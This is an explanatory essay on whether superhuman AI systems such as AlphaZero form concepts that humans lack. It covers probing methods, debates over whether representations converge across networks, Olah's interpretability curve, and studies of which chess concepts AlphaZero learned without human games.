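# Do superhuman AI systems form concepts that humans lack?

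## What would it mean for a machine to have a concept that humans lack?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that get their abilities from training instead of rules written by a programmer. Researchers who look inside them often find familiar concepts. For example, a network that plays chess represents whether the king is in check, and a network that handles text represents whether a film review is favourable. Separately trained networks also tend to organise their inputs in similar ways, and many researchers expect networks to become more alike as they become more capable. Systems that outperform people may be an exception. A program that plays a game better than any human ever has may do so partly because it uses concepts no human has.

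The question affects what people can learn from machines. It also matters for AI safety, because people who inspect a system or try to describe its goals cannot easily look for a concept they lack. Most of the direct evidence comes from board games, especially from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

### Concepts and words

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates: a mental representation, an ability, and an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. On the ability view, to have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw some inferences about them. A workable definition for machines, close to the ability view, is that a concept is a reusable distinction that helps its holder predict or act. *Bridging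 the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that must be useful for some task and leave out whatever is irrelevant. Someone who grasps the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen.

The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a stricter definition, reserving the word for elements of deliberate conscious thought that a thinker can recombine. By this standard, English speakers can hear the sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having a concept of either. AlphaZero would presumably have no concepts at all, which would settle the question before anyone examined the network. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and held that a creature without language has no concepts. The behavior of food-storing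 birds makes that hard to accept. Some species recover more than 10,000 caches in a season. In experiments, food-storing birds fetch perishable items first, and birds that have themselves stolen food move their own stores if another bird was watching. The broad definition allows both birds and networks to have concepts, and leaves open how much those concepts resemble ours.

If birds can have concepts without words, people can too. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the lower two matched the top one. English speakers got 96.5% right and Russian speakers 95.7%. When the two groups sorted twenty blues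 into light and dark, they drew the line in almost the same place. With closely similar shades, only the Russian speakers answered faster when the two candidates fell on opposite sides of the line, by about 124 milliseconds, and this advantage vanished when they had to rehearse digits silently.

Even that advantage may not be real. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task with more trials and found no gain in speed at the boundary between the two blues. Whether or not the advantage exists, English speakers can see and use a distinction for which their language has no basic word.

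### Three grades of absence

To say that humans lack a concept can therefore mean at least three things:

- People have the concept but have not named it. Call it *unnamed*.
- Nobody has the concept, but people could learn it. Call it *undiscovered*.
- People could not learn the concept, however good the teaching. Call it *unlearnable*.

The two blues are nearly unnamed in English, which has only the phrases "light blue" and "dark blue" for them. If researchers found that a chess network tracks a pawn formation that every strong player recognises but no book has a term for, that would also be an unnamed concept. Naming it would add to the vocabulary of chess without teaching those players anything new about the game.

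Many concepts that people now take for granted had to be invented before anybody could use them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives the matrix, the eigenvalue and the economy as examples. In an example from the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. The listeners are intelligent, but they lack a long chain of intermediate concepts that students today acquire in a few years. Chess may provide an example from a machine. Schut and colleagues found that four grandmasters got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of concepts extracted from it, though a study of four people is only a proof of concept.

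Nobody can give a worked example of a concept humans can't learn, since explaining it would amount to teaching it, so the case for such concepts has to rest on analogy or general argument. No one expects a food-storing bird to master eigenvalues, and it would be odd if human minds were the first to have no such limits. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that there may be concepts humans never acquire, either because of their intellectual limitations or because the sun will expand and end human life first. A concept missed only because human life ended would be undiscovered rather than unlearnable.

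Claims about machines also need to distinguish concepts that humans lack from concepts that humans cannot form. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets aside ideas that people could understand once somebody had stated them, and asks whether language models use distinctions that humans are incapable of representing. Yet its central claim is about distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, a description that also fit the eigenvalue until someone defined it.

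Evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next. A missing word does not show that nobody draws the distinction, so researchers have to test what people can do, as the colour experiments did. People might also be able to learn a concept that no human has ever used. Teaching it to someone would show that it was learnable all along, but a failed lesson is weak evidence that it can't be learned, because the physicist's audience would have failed too.

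### Networks, directions and probes

A chess network doesn't produce words, so researchers look for its concepts in the numbers it computes. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, by multiplying the previous layer's numbers by weights, adding the results, and applying a simple fixed function. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. One layer's activations form a vector, which has 16,384 entries in the late layer of AlphaZero's chess network that Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts.

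Nobody can spot a concept in such a list by eye. The standard tool for finding one is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer because it takes a reading without altering the network. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether it registers the bishop pair, meaning that the player to move still has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Two positions with the pair give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 4), and two without it give (1, 2) and (4, 5). The first number is 3 or 5 with the pair and 1 or 4 without it, so no cut-off separates the two groups. The same is true of the second number. But a linear probe can combine the numbers by subtracting the second from the first, which gives 2 and 1 for the positions with the pair and −1 for both positions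 without it.

A rule that subtracts the second of two activations from the first, and answers yes if the result is positive, is a linear probe with weights (1, −1). On graph paper, those weights point down and to the right. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly they indicate a bishop pair. Researchers who describe a concept as a direction mean a direction of this kind, with thousands of numbers instead of two. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues use the bishop pair as their simplest example in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, adjusting only the probe's weights and not the network's, and then scored it on positions left out of the training.

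A high score means that the information is present in a form that is easy to use, not just that it is present. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw contents of a computer file. The file holds more information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to save their life. The layers of a network cannot add information that the input lacked, but they can put the input's information into a more usable form.

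A high score does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. On the definition above, a distinction must affect a prediction or a move to count as a concept, so a probe's score is not enough on its own. A probe also needs labelled examples, and somebody must already have the concept to label them. A probe of this sort can therefore find the bishop pair in AlphaZero but not a concept that no chess player has thought of.

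A concept also doesn't have to be a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak claim, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features this way. The strong claim is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which no single direction captures. Schut and colleagues search only for directions and accept that they may miss concepts stored in other shapes.

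### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero consists of a network and a search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value. The value is a number that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet visited often. The visit counts give a second set of move probabilities, which reflect more information than the network's initial ones.

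Training ties the two together through self-play. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves by search, and then adjusts the network in the light of what happened. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

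Here z is the actual result and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and those of the search, π. The last term discourages large weights, θ. Suppose the network gives a quiet queen move a probability of 5%, and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%. Training raises the network's figure, so in similar positions the network will favour the queen move before any search has begun, and the search can start from there and look further. The network gradually learns to predict what the search would otherwise have to calculate.

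The program began with random play and the rules of the game. It used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, and after four hours it overtook Stockfish, the world-champion chess program of the time. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described a fuller evaluation a year later, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

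AlphaZero matters so much to this question because it learned without any human games. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it can pick up human concepts from that text. *Beyond Fixed Representations* argues that current AI systems in general inherit their concepts from their training data and do not invent them. AlphaZero is an awkward case for that view because its training data consisted of its own games, so any concepts it has did not come from human players.

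### What machines know and humans do not

Schut and colleagues call what humans know H and what machines know M. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both know, such as the worth of a bishop pair. H − M is what only humans know. It probably includes a feel for when an opponent is tired or short of time, because AlphaZero was trained to play the best move, not to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. M − H is what only machines know, and a concept in this set is a machine-only concept.

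Undiscovered and unlearnable concepts can be machine-only, but unnamed ones cannot, because they belong to H. An undiscovered concept leaves M − H as soon as somebody learns it. H has to cover everyone, so an idea that even one grandmaster uses is not machine-only. Researchers cannot survey everyone, so they estimate H from records such as databases of games, and some player may have a concept that does not appear in those records.

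Superhuman play does not by itself show that a machine has a concept humans lack. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat judged positions by features that people had designed, such as piece value, mobility and king safety. It was far stronger than any human because it applied those features to some 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 a second in the same match, which suggests that its network evaluated each one using more knowledge of chess. But AlphaZero still searched far more than people do. By DeepMind's comparison, a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves for each decision, and AlphaZero tens of thousands. A startling move may therefore come from looking further ahead and not from any concept in the network. This is one reason to study the network with the search switched off, as McGrath and colleagues did.

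New combinations of familiar concepts are harder to classify. In one line that Schut and colleagues present, AlphaZero puts a bishop where it provokes a pawn move that weakens the enemy king, retreats the bishop, and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but the grandmaster who saw this line was surprised to find the two together in a position where the usual principles suggest other moves. If the combination turns up only once, it is just a clever use of old concepts. But if the network treats it as one pattern and uses it to choose moves in many positions, it has as good a claim to be a concept as BACHELOR, which philosophers traditionally break down into UNMARRIED and MAN.

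Schut and colleagues do not try to separate new reasoning over existing knowledge from entirely new knowledge. They count both as "superhuman knowledge", so their M − H is wider than a set of wholly unfamiliar concepts would be. Their main example, a famous move by the earlier Go program AlphaGo, could be either. The difference matters for the grades of absence, because people who already have the parts of a compound concept are well placed to learn it. We can infer very little from such compounds in a machine about whether it also has unlearnable concepts. Some philosophers have doubted that learning can do more than rearrange concepts the learner already has, in which case every learnable concept would be a compound. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a detailed psychological account of how children come to grasp the natural numbers, in which learning does more than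 rearrange the concepts they already have.

A familiar concept can also look alien because the network stores it in an unexpected form. Lee and colleagues describe a case from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Researchers had trained a network on records of games and wanted to know whether it represented the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which could have suggested that the network represented the board in a way foreign to human players, or not at all. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" or "yours", the probes reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but it sorted the discs by owner rather than by colour, a distinction every Othello player knows.

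## Why expect machine concepts to converge, and why might they move away from human ones?

The Othello network learned to distinguish discs by owner, as every player does, without explicit training to do so. Cases like this have led many researchers to expect capable systems to form much the same concepts, because they all deal with the same world. Others expect machines to form increasingly human-like concepts only until they reach human skill, and then to develop concepts of their own.

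### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text should come to represent that world in the same way. A network's representation is the way its activations encode its inputs. Two representations are similar if inputs that are alike in one are also alike in the other.

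Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched an image model's arrangement of the pictures.

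"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, every extra task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on a picture's brightness, but one that must also recognise animals and judge distances has fewer options. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so if there is a best representation, they are more likely to find it. Third, networks tend to favour simple solutions, which keeps large ones from settling on needlessly complicated representations of their own.

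Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. This world consists of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a description, matches the events one to one. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

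K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and K is log 50, or about 3.9. Pictures of two events coincide exactly as often as descriptions of them do, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from descriptions arrive at the same similarities.

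Real observations do not match events one to one. It is hard to see how a photograph could convey a belief in freedom of speech, or how a description could capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that a network with less information can match a better-informed one only as far as their shared information and their capacities allow. The idealised result roughly holds for colour. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear together in pictures, and separately from language models trained only on text. Both sets of similarities were close to those that people perceive.

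### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related idea that explicitly covers human concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of something that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a wheel. Describing every atom in it would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful, such as those for its shape and rotation, are enough to work out how the wheel affects other things. According to the hypothesis, most of the physical world can be summarized this way, very different minds will arrive at the same summaries, and ordinary human concepts are approximately these summaries. If so, aliens who used wheels would also have the concept of a circle.

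If the hypothesis is right, even a very powerful AI will think in terms that people can understand, though it could still have concepts that nobody has yet. Someone who has never seen snow probably has no concept of it, but would soon form one in a cold country. Likewise, an AI with data that people have never collected might have concepts that people lack but could learn. The hypothesis is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AI will form concepts people cannot learn.

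The argument is stronger for some concepts than for others. Trees form an obvious cluster, and any mind that lives among them has reason to notice it. Betrayal depends on how human minds work, and a system that never dealt with people might have no use for the concept. People can also judge the argument only by concepts they can grasp, so they would not know if they were missing other clusters as tight and useful as trees. AISafety.info says that the few available tests, on people, some animals and AI systems, are consistent with the hypothesis, but that there are no data on generally superhuman systems and no good technical definition of a natural abstraction.

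### Do networks really become more alike?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", although researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. Several other studies from 2026 are more sceptical, and much of the dispute is about how to measure similarity.

Huh and colleagues compared networks using a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the ten items that each network places closest to it and counted how many were on both lists. A score of 1 means that the lists always match. The score between language and image models reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

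Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. For each network it builds a table of how similar every item is to every other item, and then it computes how well the two tables match. Suppose that two tiny networks each represent six pictures by a single number:

| | Two dogs | Two cats | Two lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 20 and 21 |
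| Network B | 10 and 11 | 0 and 1 | 20 and 21 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a score that compares only nearest neighbours is a perfect 1. But network A puts the cats between the dogs and the lorries, while network B puts the dogs in the middle, so the CKA score is only 0.25.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size can inflate such scores. Even two unrelated sets of random vectors get a positive CKA score if the vectors have many entries compared with the number of inputs, and larger networks have vectors with more entries. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

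To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, and recomputed the best match each time. They used these scores to set a threshold that unrelated networks would rarely exceed. They count any score below it as zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1. If the threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

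Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour scores, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the exact distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

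This conclusion may be too narrow. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that some layers get much higher CKA scores by chance than others, so correcting only the best match can remove a real trend. In one family of three language models, the correction turned a rising trend into a falling one. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested, so they regard global convergence as an open question. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible connections in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, and found that stronger models agree on more of the links. They see this as global convergence that does not require equal distances. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links two models share only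 join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the earlier measure.

Even agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million, the nearest-neighbour score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given more choice, the image model might pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. The fall comes at least partly from keeping the number of neighbours at ten while the set grew, since agreement was stable when the number grew in proportion. But the score fell much less for pairs of models that had learned from the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues compare image and language models to animals that share a world but perceive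 it differently, as a tick senses heat and a bat hears echoes.

A different kind of control, measuring networks before training, raises doubts about how much training contributes to their similarity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They also tested untrained versions of the 14 smaller models, with random weights. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Network size may have inflated the CKA scores, but nearest-neighbour scores, which are much less sensitive to size, were also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435.

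A network with random weights has learned nothing about the world, so the agreement must come from the networks' shared design and from the problems themselves. Usama and Chang conclude that training drives networks apart. Training does lower the scores, but trained networks don't necessarily have fewer concepts in common. Two untrained networks might treat two questions as alike merely because of their wording, and two trained ones might score lower even though both have a concept of negation, because they differ in many other ways. The finding means that a high score is poor evidence of shared concepts unless it clearly exceeds the score of untrained networks.

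### Agreement between machines is not agreement with people

Even if the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis is true, and every sufficiently capable network ends up with the same representation, people may not share it. Two chess programs could both learn a pattern that no grandmaster has noticed, and this would increase the measured similarity between the programs.

The data on image models even give some reason to expect a gap. Huh and colleagues summarise them as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." The world chess champion is weak compared with AlphaZero, so if competence makes systems alike, the strongest chess programs should resemble one another more than they resemble any human player. Convergence still favours a large overlap, M ∩ H, because a machine and a person need much the same distinction to recognise dogs, but it doesn't settle whether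 M − H is empty.

Networks may also resemble people partly because people wrote most of the text and took most of the photographs that networks learn from, rather than because of the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, since a specialised system may find shortcuts that work only for its own task. AlphaZero is an exception in both respects, because it learned without human games and plays only board games.

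Similar structure doesn't establish what a network represents, either. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The correlations between the state and the animals fit both readings, and finding a similar state in another network doesn't help. Landau and Keren argue that what the state represents depends on what it does for the rest of the system.

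A state that the system does not use would not count as a concept. Usama and Chang trained linear probes to detect from a model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly. When applied to a different model, a probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. The models seem to share a little information about correctness but hardly use it in that form. Average similarity between the models (measured by CKA) was 0.875 in the layers before such a probe first beats chance and 0.274 in the later layers, so they represented the question far more similarly than the steps from it to an answer.

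### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, suggested that as AI systems become more capable, their concepts will at first become more human and then less so. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, presents this idea as a curve showing how easy a system is to understand as its capability grows. The post draws on long exchanges with Olah but gives Hubinger's own interpretation.

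The curve starts high because people can read a very simple model directly. Linear regression, for example, just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The curve falls for somewhat larger models, which are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions instead. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, and the curve rises to a peak around human performance. It then falls again as the system replaces human concepts with ones that Hubinger describes as "still crisp but now quite alien".

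Olah had some evidence for the rise. Stronger image-recognition networks seemed to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. InceptionV1, for instance, was easier to understand than the less powerful AlexNet. The later fall was a conjecture, but there is a plausible argument for it. If extra capacity lets a network replace rough concepts with more accurate ones, and some human concepts are rough, then still more capacity should let it replace those too. Physicists did something similar when they gave up the idea that a particle always has a definite position and speed.

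Even if stronger systems become harder to understand, people may still be able to learn their concepts. A crisp concept may be easier to learn than a confused one, so an "alien" concept might just be one that people haven't discovered yet. Hubinger suspects that the difficulty reflects the limits of an unaided human, and that someone with enough help from AI might still understand stronger systems.

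A deeper objection is that the curve puts all concepts on one scale, with human ones partway along it, when concepts can differ in many ways at once. To match people at a task, a system needs concepts as useful as theirs, but not necessarily the same ones. A map of rivers and a map of rock formations can be equally accurate without having much in common. If concepts are like that, a network could go from below human skill to far above it without ever using human concepts, and the curve would have no peak.

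Defenders of the single scale reply that the world limits which concepts are useful. The early layers of image networks contain detectors for edges, curves and colours that people easily recognise. Many concepts in later layers look strange, but that may only be because they are poor concepts. A network that has to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories can do well with concepts that would fail at other tasks.

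Comparing networks with young children could help decide between these views. If strange concepts are just a sign of limited ability, children should have similar concepts and make similar mistakes. If children and networks of comparable skill make quite different mistakes, there is more than one set of concepts at that level of skill, and the same may be true at the adult level.

The single scale is also too simple because a network's concepts may not all fall at the same point on it. Some could be cruder than ours, some much like ours, and some better. A curve for the whole network would average over them, so it could stay high while a few important concepts became unrecognisable. Game-playing networks allow a more detailed test, because researchers can track individual human concepts as the networks pass human strength.

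### Human perception and brains

Huh and colleagues cite studies outside games in which image models resembled the brain's visual system, and in which the models agreed with people about which pictures look alike, even though nobody had trained them to imitate human perception. The researchers suggest that brains and networks have similar representations because both have to extract the structure of the same images and sounds.

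That agreement could still weaken once models become more accurate than people, and similar accuracy does not guarantee similar concepts. Networks have long been about as accurate as people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but their mistakes do not closely resemble human ones. Some of these mistakes are still easy to understand, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. Many networks also rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. This could be a sign that they have their own concepts, or it could just result from learning from still photographs instead of a moving world.

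There is more evidence about size for language models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. In most, researchers gave people and a model the same material, such as a story. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's activations, and scored the model by how well the predictions correlated with the recordings.

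Larger models generally got higher scores. In one study, each doubling of model size raised the score by about the same amount. But larger models also tend to have longer activation vectors, which give the formula more inputs. Another study therefore compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. In that comparison, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed, and the part of the score that came from training may have fallen as models grew.

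More training text does not seem to keep improving the match with the brain either. Models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, already came close to the best scores. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but did not match the brain any more closely. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, but a levelling off would fit these findings at least as well.

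Even a steady rise in the score would be little evidence about whether models have concepts that humans lack. The formula predicts brain recordings from a model's activations, so a model scores well if its activations contain whatever the recordings reflect. Anything else in the activations lowers the score little, if at all. A model with every human concept and a thousand others could still get a perfect score.

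## Which human concepts did AlphaZero learn without human games?

Chess allows a more direct test of which concepts a model has than a match with brain recordings, which reveals little about particular concepts. Players have named many of the game's concepts, and programmers have written exact rules for detecting them. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used such rules to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories, but AlphaZero learned only from its own games.

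AlphaZero's network learned many human concepts. By the end of training, simple probes on its activations could detect whether the king was in check and whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and could roughly predict Stockfish's evaluation of the position.

### Turning chess knowledge into probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. The bishop pair, for instance, is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as mobility, which depends on how many squares a player's pieces attack. The researchers took 93 functions from the hand-written evaluation code of Stockfish 8, including ones for material, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 for more specific features, such as forks, pins and doubled pawns. Both totals count variants of the same concept separately, such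 as one version for each player.

The researchers drew the training positions from 100,000 human games, along with 30,000 positions for tuning each probe and 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that a probe could not do well by always giving the same answer.

To probe for the bishop pair, they ran each position through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations of one layer, z. The probe then computes

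g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

where w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A result above 0.5 counts as "yes". For concepts with a range of values, the probe leaves out σ. Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where c is the correct answer. Suppose w · z + b comes to 2 for some position, so that g(z) is about 0.88. If the player has the bishop pair, the squared error is only 0.014, but if not, it is 0.78.

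The second part of the formula is a sparsity penalty, which penalizes every nonzero weight so that the probe uses as few activations as possible. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental features of its training positions. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on the tuning positions.

A yes-or-no probe scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. A bishop-pair probe that is right in 90% of the test positions therefore scores 0.8. For other concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. A probe that always answers with the average value gets 0.

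### What the network learned, when and where

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. Each of their "what–when–where plots" shows the results for one concept (what), with training steps along one axis (when), layers along another (where), and the probe's score as the height.

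Many of the plots have a similar shape. The score stays low in every layer until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, then rises quickly. In the trained network, the score rises through the early layers and levels off after about layer 10. From 64,000 steps on, a probe at that depth accounts for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. When the researchers probed a second AlphaZero, trained from different random weights, they got much the same plots.

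Concept scores rise gradually through the layers, partly because each step of the network's calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several layers to register that a bishop in one corner attacks a queen in the opposite corner. The score for one concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, keeps rising into the later layers. Detecting such a threat means looking one move ahead, which the network evidently does without the search.

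The probe's errors also suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead to some extent. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search always follows a series of exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to take the capture into account, and the probe's errors reflect this difference between the programs.

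Probes did badly at counting a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop, and for a few concepts the score was close to zero in every layer. Pawn concepts failed more often than others. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe may need many weights to account for them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

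### Ruling out simpler explanations

A high score is not conclusive either, because the information might have been easy to read before AlphaZero learned anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their scores with three baselines.

The researchers also trained probes on the raw input, which includes a grid of 64 zeros and ones marking the player's bishops. A probe could detect nearly every bishop pair by adding up those 64 numbers and checking whether the total is above 1.5, although the training penalty discourages using so many weights. High probe accuracy for the bishop pair in a later layer would therefore not prove that the network had computed anything. By contrast, probes predict Stockfish's overall score poorly from the input but well from layer 10, so the layers in between must do most of the computation needed to predict it.

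The second baseline was the untrained network. Its random weights turn the input into thousands of arbitrary combinations, some of which a probe may be able to use by chance. Usama and Chang's study of language models showed how misleading a score can be without this comparison. AlphaZero's scores for many concepts were low before training and much higher afterwards, so the increase came from training.

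For the third baseline, the researchers replaced the concept's values with random numbers. The probe scored zero on the test positions in every layer, so its high scores for real concepts do not come from an ability to fit any set of labels.

### From material to king safety

A concept that can be read from the network may have little to do with its evaluation of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts. They first used only the difference between the two players in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights that best predicted the evaluation show how much each piece counts in it. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

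The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable.

Kramnik reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he thought had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 of 100 games against the one from 32,000, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, since the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. He thought the version from 128,000 steps was better still at judging which attacks would succeed.

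He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or the game within a few moves, before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by starting games from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. If tactics came first, a later version's lead over an earlier one should be larger in the sharp openings. The lead of the 64,000-step version over the 32,000-step version was only slightly larger there, at an estimated 365 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) compared with 343 in the quiet openings.

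### A different route through the openings

AlphaZero learned chess in a different order than people did historically. McGrath and colleagues compared its preferences for White's first move with those in recorded human games, using entropy to measure how widely the choices were spread. If a player always makes the same move, the entropy is 0 bits. If all 20 first moves are equally likely, it is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

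| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the twentieth century) |
| AlphaZero | 4.32 bits (before training) | 2.86 bits (after a million steps) |

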